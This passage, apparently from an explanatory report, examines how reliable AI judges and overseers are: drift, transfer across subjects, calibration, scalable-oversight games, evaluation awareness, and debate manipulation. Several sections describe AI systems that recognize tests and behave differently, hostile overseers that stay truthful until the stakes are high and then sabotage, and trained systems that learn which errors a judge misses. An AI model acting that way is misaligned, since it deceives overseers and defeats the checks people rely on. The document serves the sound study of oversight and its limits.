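With too few anchor items, the method can miss a change or, worse, attribute it to the wrong system. With 50 items and one anchor score per 20 answers, it detected the switch to the new model in only 7% of trials. In another experiment, Li artificially made the judge much harsher. The smaller anchor set reacted so slowly that the method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 trials. With 200 items and more frequent checks, it made this mistake in none of the trials.

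The recommended setup costs about 64% as much as having the main judge score every answer, and the anchor scores account for less than a third of that. It has some important gaps:

- If the judge and the chatbot both change, the method reports only the judge. Half of the 120 trials in each column of the table were of this kind, and Li counted that verdict as correct.
- The anchor items can go out of date if people's standards change, so someone has to rate new ones from time to time.
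- The test pools all topics, so it may miss a judge that has changed only on, say, computer code.
- The test tracks the average gap, so it could also miss a judge that has become less accurate without becoming harsher or more lenient.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, tracking the share of anchor items on which the judge agrees with the human label would help with the last problem.

### Retesting after an update

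When developers know that a judge is about to change, they can test the new version before using it rather than wait for an alarm, often with few new labels. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 recent outputs, and their pass-or-fail verdicts differ on only 60. Even without any labels, the developer knows that accuracy on these outputs can't have changed by more than three percentage points, because the two versions gave the same verdict on all the others.

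An expert can then label only those 60 outputs. If the new version is right on 40 of them and the old one on 20, accuracy has risen by 20 in 2,000, or one percentage point, with a margin of about 0.8 points. If the old version's record showed 90% accuracy on similar cases, with a margin of three points, the new version's accuracy is about 91%, with a margin only slightly larger. The old record remains useful because the developer has measured the difference between the versions.

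Labeling only the outputs on which the two versions disagree saves much less work when they disagree often. If they differed on 600 of the 2,000 outputs, labeling a random 100 of those would leave a margin of about six percentage points on the change in accuracy. The developer might then do better to treat the new version as a new candidate and test it on the full set of labeled cases. Whether disagreements are common or rare, changes from "fail" to "pass" are worth counting separately, because accuracy can stay level while the judge starts to miss more bad outputs.

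The comparison requires the old version's verdicts, and the provider may withdraw that version before anyone collects them. A developer should save each verdict with the output judged, the exact instructions and the model version. To detect unannounced changes, the developer can regularly test the judge on anchor items and keep a CUSUM chart of its errors on newly labeled cases.

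## Whether skill carries over to other subjects and stronger systems

An overseer whose skill never changes can still be wrong for the next job. *Transfer* is the degree to which skill shown on one kind of case holds on another. The new cases can differ from the old ones in three ways:

- They may be about another subject, as when a judge of history essays starts grading medical advice. The old record is evidence of whatever skills both jobs need, such as careful reading, but not of medical knowledge.
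- They may be harder. The old record then works best as a ceiling, because an evaluator who is right 95% of the time on easy cases will rarely do better on hard ones and may do much worse. If the record covers several levels of difficulty, a developer can also see how quickly accuracy falls and extend that trend a little way.
- They may come from a more capable AI system. The old record shows that the overseer can catch the mistakes weaker systems make. A stronger system probably makes fewer of those, and the mistakes it still makes may be harder to see.

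### What human experts carry with them

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied its successes, for example among firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn them through practice and feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or predict politics years ahead usually don't, even when they feel confident.

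These conditions apply to tasks rather than people. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors who are good with hard data, such as unpaid invoices, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A developer who moves an evaluator from computer code to medical advice should therefore ask whether that evaluator has ever had feedback on medical advice.

Forecasting skill seems to carry over between topics better than this would suggest. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) found that experts were about as accurate outside their specialties as within them, though this mostly shows that specialist knowledge added little. The Good Judgment Project asked about topics as different as elections and oil prices, and its forecasters' overall scores were highly reliable. That could reflect a general skill, but a forecaster who was excellent on one topic and average on the rest would also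 have had a fairly consistent total score.

Testing directly whether skill carries over requires the same people to judge two kinds of case. Mark Frank and Paul Ekman did this for lie detection in *The Ability to Detect Deceit Generalizes Across Different Types of High-Stake Lies* (1997). Observers judged whether some men were lying about a mock theft and whether others were lying about their opinions. Those who were more accurate on one set tended to be more accurate on the other, and a second experiment produced the same result. Frank and Ekman's explanation was that both kinds of lie had high stakes and so produced emotional cues. If that is right, the skill carried over because both sets contained those cues, and the result gives no reason to expect the same observers to catch a calm liar.

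### AI judges ranked on several tests

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench uses human preferences as its labels, JudgeBench uses objective correctness, and RewardBench uses pairs in which one answer has been marked as better. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the labels for four of the judges:

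| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 92.0% |

Llama scores almost as well as Gemini on MT-Bench but 30 points lower on JudgeBench, where its rank among the 21 judges falls from 5th to 20th (by agreement corrected for chance). Based on the published figures, the rank correlation is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.51 between MT-Bench and either of the others. This is partly because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close together that small differences can change the order. But judging which answer people like is also a different task from judging which answer is right.

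How much is a record in another subject worth? Take the earlier group of overseers, whose true accuracy averages 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points. In that group, n checked cases have a reliability of n/(n + 51), which is also the share of the variation in skill that the scores can predict. If skill in two subjects has a correlation of r, then even a perfect measurement in the old subject predicts only r² of the variation in the new one. Setting the two shares equal gives

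n = 51r² / (1 − r²).

An endlessly long record in the old subject is as informative as about 18 checked cases in the new one if the correlation is 0.51, and about 190 if it is 0.89. The benchmark correlations are only rough estimates of r, but the calculation shows why a short test in the new subject can be more useful than thousands of verdicts in the old one.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found more stable rankings. The researchers tested seven AI judges on six benchmarks, showing them each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often they chose the better answer both times. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. This measure penalizes judges that favor whichever answer comes first, a habit that may well carry over between subjects. Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only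 seven judges.

Rankings on particular skills carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led overall on a benchmark that Li and colleagues built by planting errors in answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led on JudgeBench. On a hard subset of the planted errors, the two judges that were best at noticing a missing qualification were among the worst three overall. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict this skill. But those two judges scored only 57% and 52% on 30 such items, where guessing would score 50%. The other five scored between 33% and 38%, so strong judges' preference for the incomplete answer may explain the result better than weak judges' skill at finding omissions.

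### Correcting a judge's confidence in a new subject

Even when a judge's ranking carries over, its stated probabilities may not. A developer can use labeled cases to correct an overconfident judge. *Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, so a constant of 2 turns 90% into 75%. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, so it can also raise or lower every probability.

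Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, audited whether such corrections work in a new subject. Thirteen AI judges stated the probability that an answer was right, in eight subjects with 40 answers each, including math, code and summarization. For every ordered pair of subjects, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 answers from one and tested it on 24 from the other. They kept the other 16 answers in the new subject for comparison, to see what a few local labels could do. They repeated the test for eight of the judges with answers from a second model, which made 1,176 transfers in all. These are the main results, from 448 transfers with eight small judges:

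| Correction | Source of labels | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other subject | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other subject | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other subjects | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers in the new subject | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new subject did better than 24 from another one. But even the best correction only lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50% every time. Temperature scaling may have transferred well mainly because moving an overconfident judge's estimates toward 50% is safe in any subject. Platt scaling can also carry over the share of right answers from the old subject, which is risky when that share changes.

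Corrections from another subject were riskier for better judges. With four larger models, a Platt correction from another subject worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model in the audit, had a Brier score of 0.232 before correction. Platt corrections from other subjects raised its score by 0.052 on average, while corrections based on 16 local labels lowered it by the same amount.

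Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy between the two subjects was a weak guide to bad transfers. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a range that included zero, and only 0.09 for the second model's answers.

An example from their proofs shows why. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are accurate. In a new subject, the answers rated 25% might be right 75% of the time, and those rated 75% right only 25% of the time. Half of all answers are still right, so the gap is zero, but the judge's probabilities are now badly wrong. The audit used only 40 answers per subject and mostly small judges, so it can't give precise error rates for today's best models, but this mathematical point applies to any judge.

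### A transfer that mostly worked

Hallmen and André (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*. They used 195 recordings of students in simulated conversations about tick bites, vaccination or a child's schooling. Experts had rated each student's overall performance. Four AI judges read the transcripts and scored skills such as paraphrasing and showing empathy. Hallmen and André then trained a statistical model to predict the experts' ratings from those scores and from nonverbal measurements such as smiling and tone of voice.

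When the model was trained on two kinds of conversation and tested on the third, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.42 for a model trained and tested on the same kind. The first model had more training data, but it still reached 0.51 when the amounts were equal. Most of the predictive power came from the AI judges' scores. When the models used only those scores and were tested on identical groups of sessions, the two approaches did almost equally well. It is therefore safer to conclude that training on other kinds of conversation worked about as well as training on the same kind than that it worked better.

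The three kinds of conversation had much in common. All three sets came from one German university, were in one language, and involved students in simulated conversations. The experts' rating forms came from different theories of counseling but covered many of the same techniques, and all ended in an overall rating. The same AI judges scored every set. Conversations with real patients or from another country would be a harder test of transfer.

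The success was also limited to ranking. Among sessions that experts rated from 2 to 5, the average predictions ranged only from 3.28 to 3.94. Hallmen and André recommend using the system to find the weakest sessions, not to assign grades.

### Harder cases

A judge that is accurate on ordinary cases can still struggle on hard ones. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a correct and an incorrect answer that GPT-4o gave to the same question on different attempts, so the wrong answers tend to be plausible. As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 79.5% of MT-Bench pairs but only 56.6% of JudgeBench pairs, counting a verdict as wrong if it changed when the answers swapped places.

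A judge's accuracy was also close to its accuracy at answering the questions itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions. The two scores differed more within subjects, where models were better at judging than solving in math but worse in code. Still, a developer can learn something about a judge's limits by asking it to solve the cases it will judge.

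These scores are out of date, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% shows, but which cases are hard depends on the judge, and the newest judges will have hard cases too. Li and colleagues compared seven judges on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, a version with added features meant to mislead judges. The judges ranked in the same order on both, but their scores fell by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right regardless of which answer came first on 66% of the original pairs and only 16% of the new ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87% to 71%. The judges' original scores correctly predicted their ranking on the new pairs but poorly predicted how often each would be right.

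### Overseeing a more capable system

Tan and colleagues also built a set of answer pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than GPT-4o at these problems. All five judges they tested did worse on the new pairs. Four lost one to seven points, and Claude, judging its own answers, fell from 64% to 45%. This suggests that a better system's mistakes are harder to spot, although the two sets also had different mixes of questions.

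Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in capability widens. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop a system that is trying to get away with something. Each model received two *Elo ratings*, a kind of score that comes from chess, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the system. The chance that the overseer wins is

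P = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

The overseer has a 50% chance if its rating equals the system's, 36% if the system's rating is 100 points higher, 24% if it is 200 points higher and 9% if it is 400 points higher.

These ratings cover only one game, so the researchers compared them with a measure of general ability, the ratings models earn from users on the website Chatbot Arena. They expected that as general ability increased, skill at a game would stay flat until models could play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once they played as well as the game allows. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

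The slopes of those lines determine how quickly oversight gets harder. Suppose an overseer leads a system of equal general ability by 200 game points, and each extra point of general ability gives a system one more game point. The overseer wins 76% of the time against the equally capable system, 50% against one that is 200 points more capable, and 24% against one that is 400 points more capable. If each point of general ability added only half a game point, the overseer would still win half the time against a system 400 points more capable.

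The four main games had quite different slopes:

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Helps judges, not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behavior in a program | Helps both sides, attackers more | 10.0% |
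| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Helps overseers, not the AI | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The figures already assume the best use of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each have a 90% chance of success will both succeed only 81% of the time. The estimated success rates generally fall further for larger gaps.

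The success rates are unlikely to hold outside the games. Engels and colleagues played single rounds and used them to calculate the results of nested oversight, assuming that the steps don't affect one another and that the linear trends continue. The models were following instructions to deceive, and role-playing an escape is easier than escaping. Many of the planted flaws in the code would have been obvious to a person. Smarter attackers did better in that game because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because the flaws were better hidden. In debate, the researchers assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, although two capable systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

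The method may be more useful than the numbers. A record against one weak system can't show a trend. If a developer tests an overseer against several systems of increasing ability, the results show how fast its success rate is falling, which is some evidence of how it will do against the next system. That evidence gets weaker the further the next system is from those already tested, and a system that looks for the overseer's particular weaknesses could lower the success rate more than the trend suggests.

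### Subjects whose answers nobody can check

The hardest case for transfer is questions where a developer can never find out whether the overseer was right. Carlsmith considers this problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which discusses research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Experiments can show that an empirical idea is wrong, and people are fairly good at checking mathematical proofs. Carlsmith calls the rest *conceptual research*, where the only way to evaluate a claim is to think and argue about it. Examples include philosophy, long-range predictions, and some arguments that an AI system is safe.

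The distinction depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that others could test, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating empirical science and a weak one in conceptual subjects, where disagreements can last for centuries. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, since people in conceptual subjects don't get the feedback they would need to learn from.

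Carlsmith proposes studying transfer on tasks where people can still check the results. For example, a developer who can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3, could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the AI will also cope with level 3. For tests closer to conceptual work, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find the ones they had missed, or ask an AI to predict events that happened after its training data ends. Carlsmith adds that this kind of evidence fails if the AI is deliberately behaving well on the cases people can check.

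*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the approach could fail even with an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An AI trained on checkable substitutes for such tasks may learn only the substitutes. For example, a developer who wants an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the AI could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. Nobody could measure this failure directly, because that would require being able to evaluate the experiments.

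They see two ways to validate a substitute task. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict when it will work. The other is to get better at evaluating the real task, for example by breaking it into smaller questions that people can answer. But some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgments, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another.

Combining the answers is also hard, because they may share the same mistake. Suppose the odds that an AI system is safe start out even, and ten studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. The odds of safety rise to about 59,000 to 1 if the studies are independent, but only to 3 to 1 if they all rest on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence. An overseer could judge every study correctly and still be far too confident that the system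 is safe, by treating the studies as independent when they aren't.

Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that transfer to such tasks is impossible, and some of the experiments they recommend resemble Carlsmith's. One tests whether non-experts with AI help reach the experts' answers to questions that only experts can check. Another uses finished research that is too recent for the AI to have seen. An overseer that fails these tests probably shouldn't be trusted with harder questions. Passing is weaker evidence, because the tests can't reveal mistakes that the experts also make.

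## Records made under observation or against an adapting opponent

The last premise is that scored and unscored verdicts come from the same process. This can be false even when the record is long, correctly labeled, and from the right subject. The overseer may behave differently when it expects to be checked. Even if the overseer doesn't change, the AI system under review may learn, through training or its own reasoning, which mistakes the overseer misses.

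### Telling the truth in order to be believed later

Economists studied the first problem long before anyone used AI judges. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser. The adviser may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains when the listener is wrong, and the listener can learn which only from the adviser's conduct. An enemy therefore benefits from giving accurate, valuable advice until the listener trusts the advice and enough is at stake, and then lying.

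Suppose a lie gains the enemy 1 point on a routine question and 100 points on an important one, and the first lie ends the relationship. If the enemy thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the important question will come later, it should answer routine questions truthfully. Intelligence services have acted on this logic. The CIA's *Observations on Double Agent* describes Soviet services giving up information valuable enough to convince the other side that a double agent was genuine.

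*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a related five-round example about a board filling a political post. Its numbers also fit a developer who chooses in each round between using an overseer and falling back on a dull but safe method. A sound verdict is worth 1 to the developer, a sabotaged verdict 0 and the fallback 0.5. A well-meaning overseer always gives sound verdicts. A hostile one gets 3 points for sabotage, 2 for a sound verdict and 1 if the developer uses the fallback. The developer learns after each round whether the verdict was sound, and initially believes there is a one-in-three chance that the overseer means well.

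In a single round, the developer would choose the fallback. With five rounds, the developer can use the overseer, because even a hostile one has reason to behave at first. Sabotage in round one would earn it 3 points and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 7, while waiting earns it 10 on average. This is what happens to the developer's belief if every verdict is sound:

| Round | Chance that a hostile overseer gives a sound verdict | Probability of good intent afterward |
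|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1/3 |
| 2 | 100% | 1/3 |
| 3 | 100% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 50% | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0% | 1 |

By Bayes' rule, each sound verdict multiplies the odds of good intent by the chance that a well-meaning overseer would give it, divided by the chance that a hostile one would. In the first three rounds both chances are 100%, so the odds don't change, and they wouldn't change after a hundred such rounds either. A sound verdict is informative only when a hostile overseer might have given an unsound one. A developer who wrongly assumed that hostile overseers sabotage half their verdicts from the start would double the odds each time and put the probability of good intent at 80% after three rounds. Even after four sound verdicts in a row, the fifth has a 50% chance of being sound.

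The developer does fairly well in this example, with an expected total of about 4.2 compared with 2.5 from the fallback. Salonen and Wiberg point out that the board is better off not knowing the candidate's type, because a candidate known to be hostile would have no reason to behave. But all five rounds are equally important here, whereas a developer usually gives a trusted overseer bigger decisions.

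*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which the parties choose how much depends on each decision. The person receiving the advice may be the biased one in this model, but a biased overseer has a similar incentive to imitate an unbiased one. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement starts with small stakes and raises them. This keeps a biased partner cooperative for longer, but it doesn't reliably expose the bias early, and the partner acts on that bias in the last and largest decision. Promoting an overseer gradually therefore limits the early losses but doesn't make the final promotion safe.

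### Honest overseers who act differently when scored

Scored and unscored verdicts can differ without any hostility, as with the crowdworkers who passed a screening test and then rushed the paid work. Annotators who learn to recognize test questions can do the same thing continuously, by taking care over those questions and hurrying through the rest. If they recognize a share r of the checks, then

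measured accuracy = r × careful accuracy + (1 − r) × ordinary accuracy.

An annotator may be right 95% of the time when careful and 75% otherwise. If they recognize 60% of the checks and are careful only on those, they will score 87% on the checks but only 75% on ordinary work.

Rankings can distort forecasts too. Suppose a contest rewards only the top forecaster and has five unrelated questions, each about an event with a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% every time has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a best possible score of 0.09. Someone who says 100% every time has a worse expected score, 0.30, but about a one in six chance of a perfect 0. A forecaster who wants to win may well say 100% in the contest and still say 70% when a friend asks for advice.

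Even an overseer with the same aims as the developer can have a reason to misreport. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants the listener to decide well but also wants to avoid looking biased, so that the listener will pay attention next time. For example, an evaluator might be right 90% of the time, while the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator passes everything. If good and bad outputs are equally common and the evaluator reports honestly, a "fail" is fully credible and leaves a 10% chance that the output is good. A "pass" raises the chance from 50% to only 63%.

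Failing an output therefore improves the evaluator's reputation and passing one damages it. In Morris's model, this is true even when the outcome later proves the "pass" right. An honest evaluator may start failing good outputs to keep the developer's trust, and if reputation matters enough, the verdicts contain no information. But Morris also finds that concern for reputation restrains biased advisers, and that early advice can help the listener identify them. Any of these effects can be the largest, so watching an overseer for signs of bias may improve its verdicts or make them worse.

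### AI models that can recognize a test

An AI overseer could behave differently under test only if it could tell it was being tested, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of AI systems being evaluated and 333 of AI systems in real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

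*EvalDetectBench* measures how well models can recognize a test when asked directly. Its scores don't show how often a model would consider the question unprompted, or whether it would then act differently. There is some evidence that recognizing a test affects behavior. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers altered the parts of a model's internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and its safety-related behavior changed.

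*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate evaluation prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. This is limited evidence of evaluation awareness, because test prompts also differ from real ones in style and subject, and a classifier might pick up those differences even if the model does not infer that it is being watched.

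Neither study used models as overseers, so it is still unknown how often AI judges grade differently when they are being tested. But a developer can no longer assume that an AI judge can't tell a benchmark from ordinary work.

### An overseer whose opponent improves

An overseer's record can also go out of date even if the overseer hasn't changed. Suppose 90% of a system's errors are obvious, and a judge catches 95% of the obvious errors and 40% of the subtle ones, or about 90% overall. If the developer then trains the system on the judge's verdicts, so that each kind of error survives in proportion to how often the judge missed it, more than half of the surviving errors will be subtle, and the judge will catch only 64% of them all. After another round like this, it will catch 43%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards approval favors whatever the judge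 approves.

The New York University debate experiment of 2023 gave an early measurement of how much the opponent matters. Judges who consulted a single human adviser were right 74% of the time overall, compared with 84% in human debates. Michael and colleagues report that advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Since about half the advisers argued for the right answer, the judges must have been right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. If only one adviser in ten had argued for the wrong answer, the judges would have been right about 85% of the time overall, and that figure would not have shown their 40% error rate against dishonest advisers.

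The GPT-4 consultants in that experiment were poor liars. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended a right one, perhaps because clumsy lies were easy to spot. A developer who had tested judges only against that model would have thought them very good at resisting deception. Today's models are far more capable, so those results are mainly of historical interest. They show that a judge's skill at catching one liar is a poor guide to their skill at catching a better one. The perfect records of the two best debate judges have the same limitation.

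Consultancy makes judges look worse in one respect, because a real AI assistant is usually trying to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setup, in which people saw the answer a model had actually given and knew that it was right most of the time. In one study, participants who checked the answers through online research became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In another, reading the model's arguments for both sides helped people when its answer was wrong, but did not help overall. An overseer who checks a usually reliable system may therefore become more confident in its errors.

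### Debates built to exploit biases

In an October 2026 experiment, larger than the last, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether an opposing debater protects judges from manipulation (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). They had AI models debate four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They rewrote one side's arguments to appeal to one of four known biases, such as the tendency to be impressed by length or technical language. This produced 64 manipulated debates, half with the true side rewritten and half with the false side, which they used alongside four ordinary ones. Each of 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

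The manipulation shifted verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (range 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate correctly identified the side that used the manipulation. Those who did chose that side less often than the others (48% against 63%), but were no better at finding the culprit.

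The qualities a developer might look for in a judge didn't help:

- People who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.
- Accuracy didn't rise with experience of judging debates or taking part in them.
- People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who didn't.
- Familiarity with the bias in question made no difference to how often people followed it.

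Every participant had a 100% approval rate on the recruitment platform, but only about 52% of them found the culprit, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. An approval rate reflects whether earlier clients accepted a person's work, which may be weak evidence of good judgment. Because everyone had the same rate, the experiment can't show whether people with lower rates would have judged worse.

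Accuracy was about as low in the ordinary debates, at 51%. The experiment therefore shows that rhetoric can change verdicts, but it doesn't show that rhetoric made good judges bad. Because the judges were so close to chance, there was also little skill that confidence or experience could predict. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but each story had a fixed speaking order. This compares two stories with two others, so some or all of the gap could be due to easier mysteries. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because the researchers manipulated both sides of every story.

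The effect is probably larger than an unselected set of debates would show, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. But the debaters were just following instructions, and a system trained against the same judges for a long time might find arguments that work much better.

### Checks that the overseer can't anticipate

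The simplest way to deal with an overseer who behaves differently when tested is to check real work at random, as in the review of unflagged outputs described earlier. If the developer checks 5% of verdicts and a check always exposes sabotage, an overseer who sabotages 60 verdicts has about a 5% chance of going undetected, while one who sabotages a single verdict has a 95% chance. Random checks therefore catch carelessness and habitual bias well but do little to prevent one well-timed betrayal. A developer can instead check every high-stakes verdict, though that gives up much of the labor the overseer was supposed to save. Both methods also require that somebody can eventually tell whether a verdict was right.

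If the developer must use prepared tests, the tests should look like ordinary work. The method in *EvalDetectBench* can measure how easily models recognize a given test, so developers can replace the ones that models spot easily. But a low score could also mean that the researchers' questions failed to draw out a model's ability to recognize tests. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which is doubtful for a model trying to hide what it knows. And a test that looks like routine work shows only how the overseer behaves in routine work. In the five-round example, the developer learned nothing until the overseer had a reason to betray, and high-stakes decisions are hard to imitate convincingly.

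When a system adapts, the developer needs fresh cases from its current version and cases in which people or models try to fool the overseer. If those people or models aren't good at it, the new record can make the overseer look more reliable than it is. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies, so the judges' high accuracy may partly reflect the debaters' mistakes.

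Evidence about motives can also come from outside the record. A developer can ask who pays the overseer and whether it gains from a particular verdict, or, for an AI, how its makers trained it and what its internal activity shows. If the developer in the five-round example found evidence four times as likely for a well-meaning overseer as for a hostile one, the probability of good intent would rise from one third to two thirds, a larger increase than the first four sound verdicts produced together. But it is hard to know that the factor is four. Researchers can detect that a model internally distinguishes tests from real use, but that falls far short of identifying its intentions, and a hostile overseer has as much reason to fake outside evidence as to fake a good record.

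## How much evidence a given use requires

No record can rule out every future mistake, so a developer has to decide how many mistakes a job can tolerate. That depends on what a wrong verdict costs compared with the cost of checking. Relying on an overseer without checking makes sense when

error rate × cost of an error < cost of a check.

Suppose checking a verdict costs $5 and missing an error costs $5,000. Skipping the check then saves money only if the overseer is wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 verdicts. If a missed error costs $50, the limit is one in ten, which many overseers could meet.

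The rule assumes that checks find every error. If they find only 80%, each check is worth less, and the limit loosens to one in 800. The rule should also count only errors that have the stated cost. If 5% of outputs are bad and only missed bad outputs are expensive, an overseer that catches 98% of them makes one expensive error per 1,000 outputs, however many false alarms it raises.

### What a clean record shows

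If the overseer's true error rate is p, the chance of n correct verdicts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on p is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. It is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, a developer needs at least 2,995 cases, all without an error, which cost about $15,000 to check. If the overseer makes one error, the developer needs about 4,740 cases.

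Many overseers who are good enough would fail this test. One with a true error rate of one in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error. Even at one in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

Testing on known bad outputs can save a lot of labeling, as it can when measuring sensitivity, if the known bad outputs are as hard to catch as real ones. An overseer who catches all of 149 known bad outputs has a miss rate of at most 2%, at the same 95% confidence level. If 5% of outputs are bad, that again means at most one missed bad output per 1,000 outputs.

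A different calculation gives a much smaller number. Suppose the developer starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). After n clean cases, the expected error rate is 1/(n + 2), so it reaches one in 1,000 after 998 clean cases.

The two answers differ because the expected rate is an average, while the upper bound includes a margin of safety. With a uniform prior, there is still a 37% chance after 998 clean cases that the true error rate is above one in 1,000. A developer who wanted to be 95% sure that the rate was below that limit would need 2,994 clean cases, almost exactly what the rule of three requires.

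The cost rule depends on the expected rate, so 998 is the right number for a developer who faces many small losses that simply add up and finds the uniform prior reasonable. The upper bound is better when the developer has to convince a regulator or customer who may not share that prior, or when a few errors could do damage that later savings wouldn't repair. The uniform prior is also less neutral than it sounds, because it implies that an untested overseer will get half its verdicts wrong on average and has only a one in 1,000 chance of being good enough.

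Even a long clean record is weak evidence that a much longer future will be free of errors. Under the uniform prior, the chance that n clean cases will be followed by another n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. After 2,995 clean verdicts, the chance of getting through another 100,000 without an error is about 3%. Those odds are acceptable when each error costs $5,000, because skipping 100,000 checks saves $500,000, but not when a single error would be a catastrophe.

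### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

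An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for t hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have watched a billion already, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could make up for a shorter test, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on those beliefs. For example, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million only if they essentially believed this before the test.

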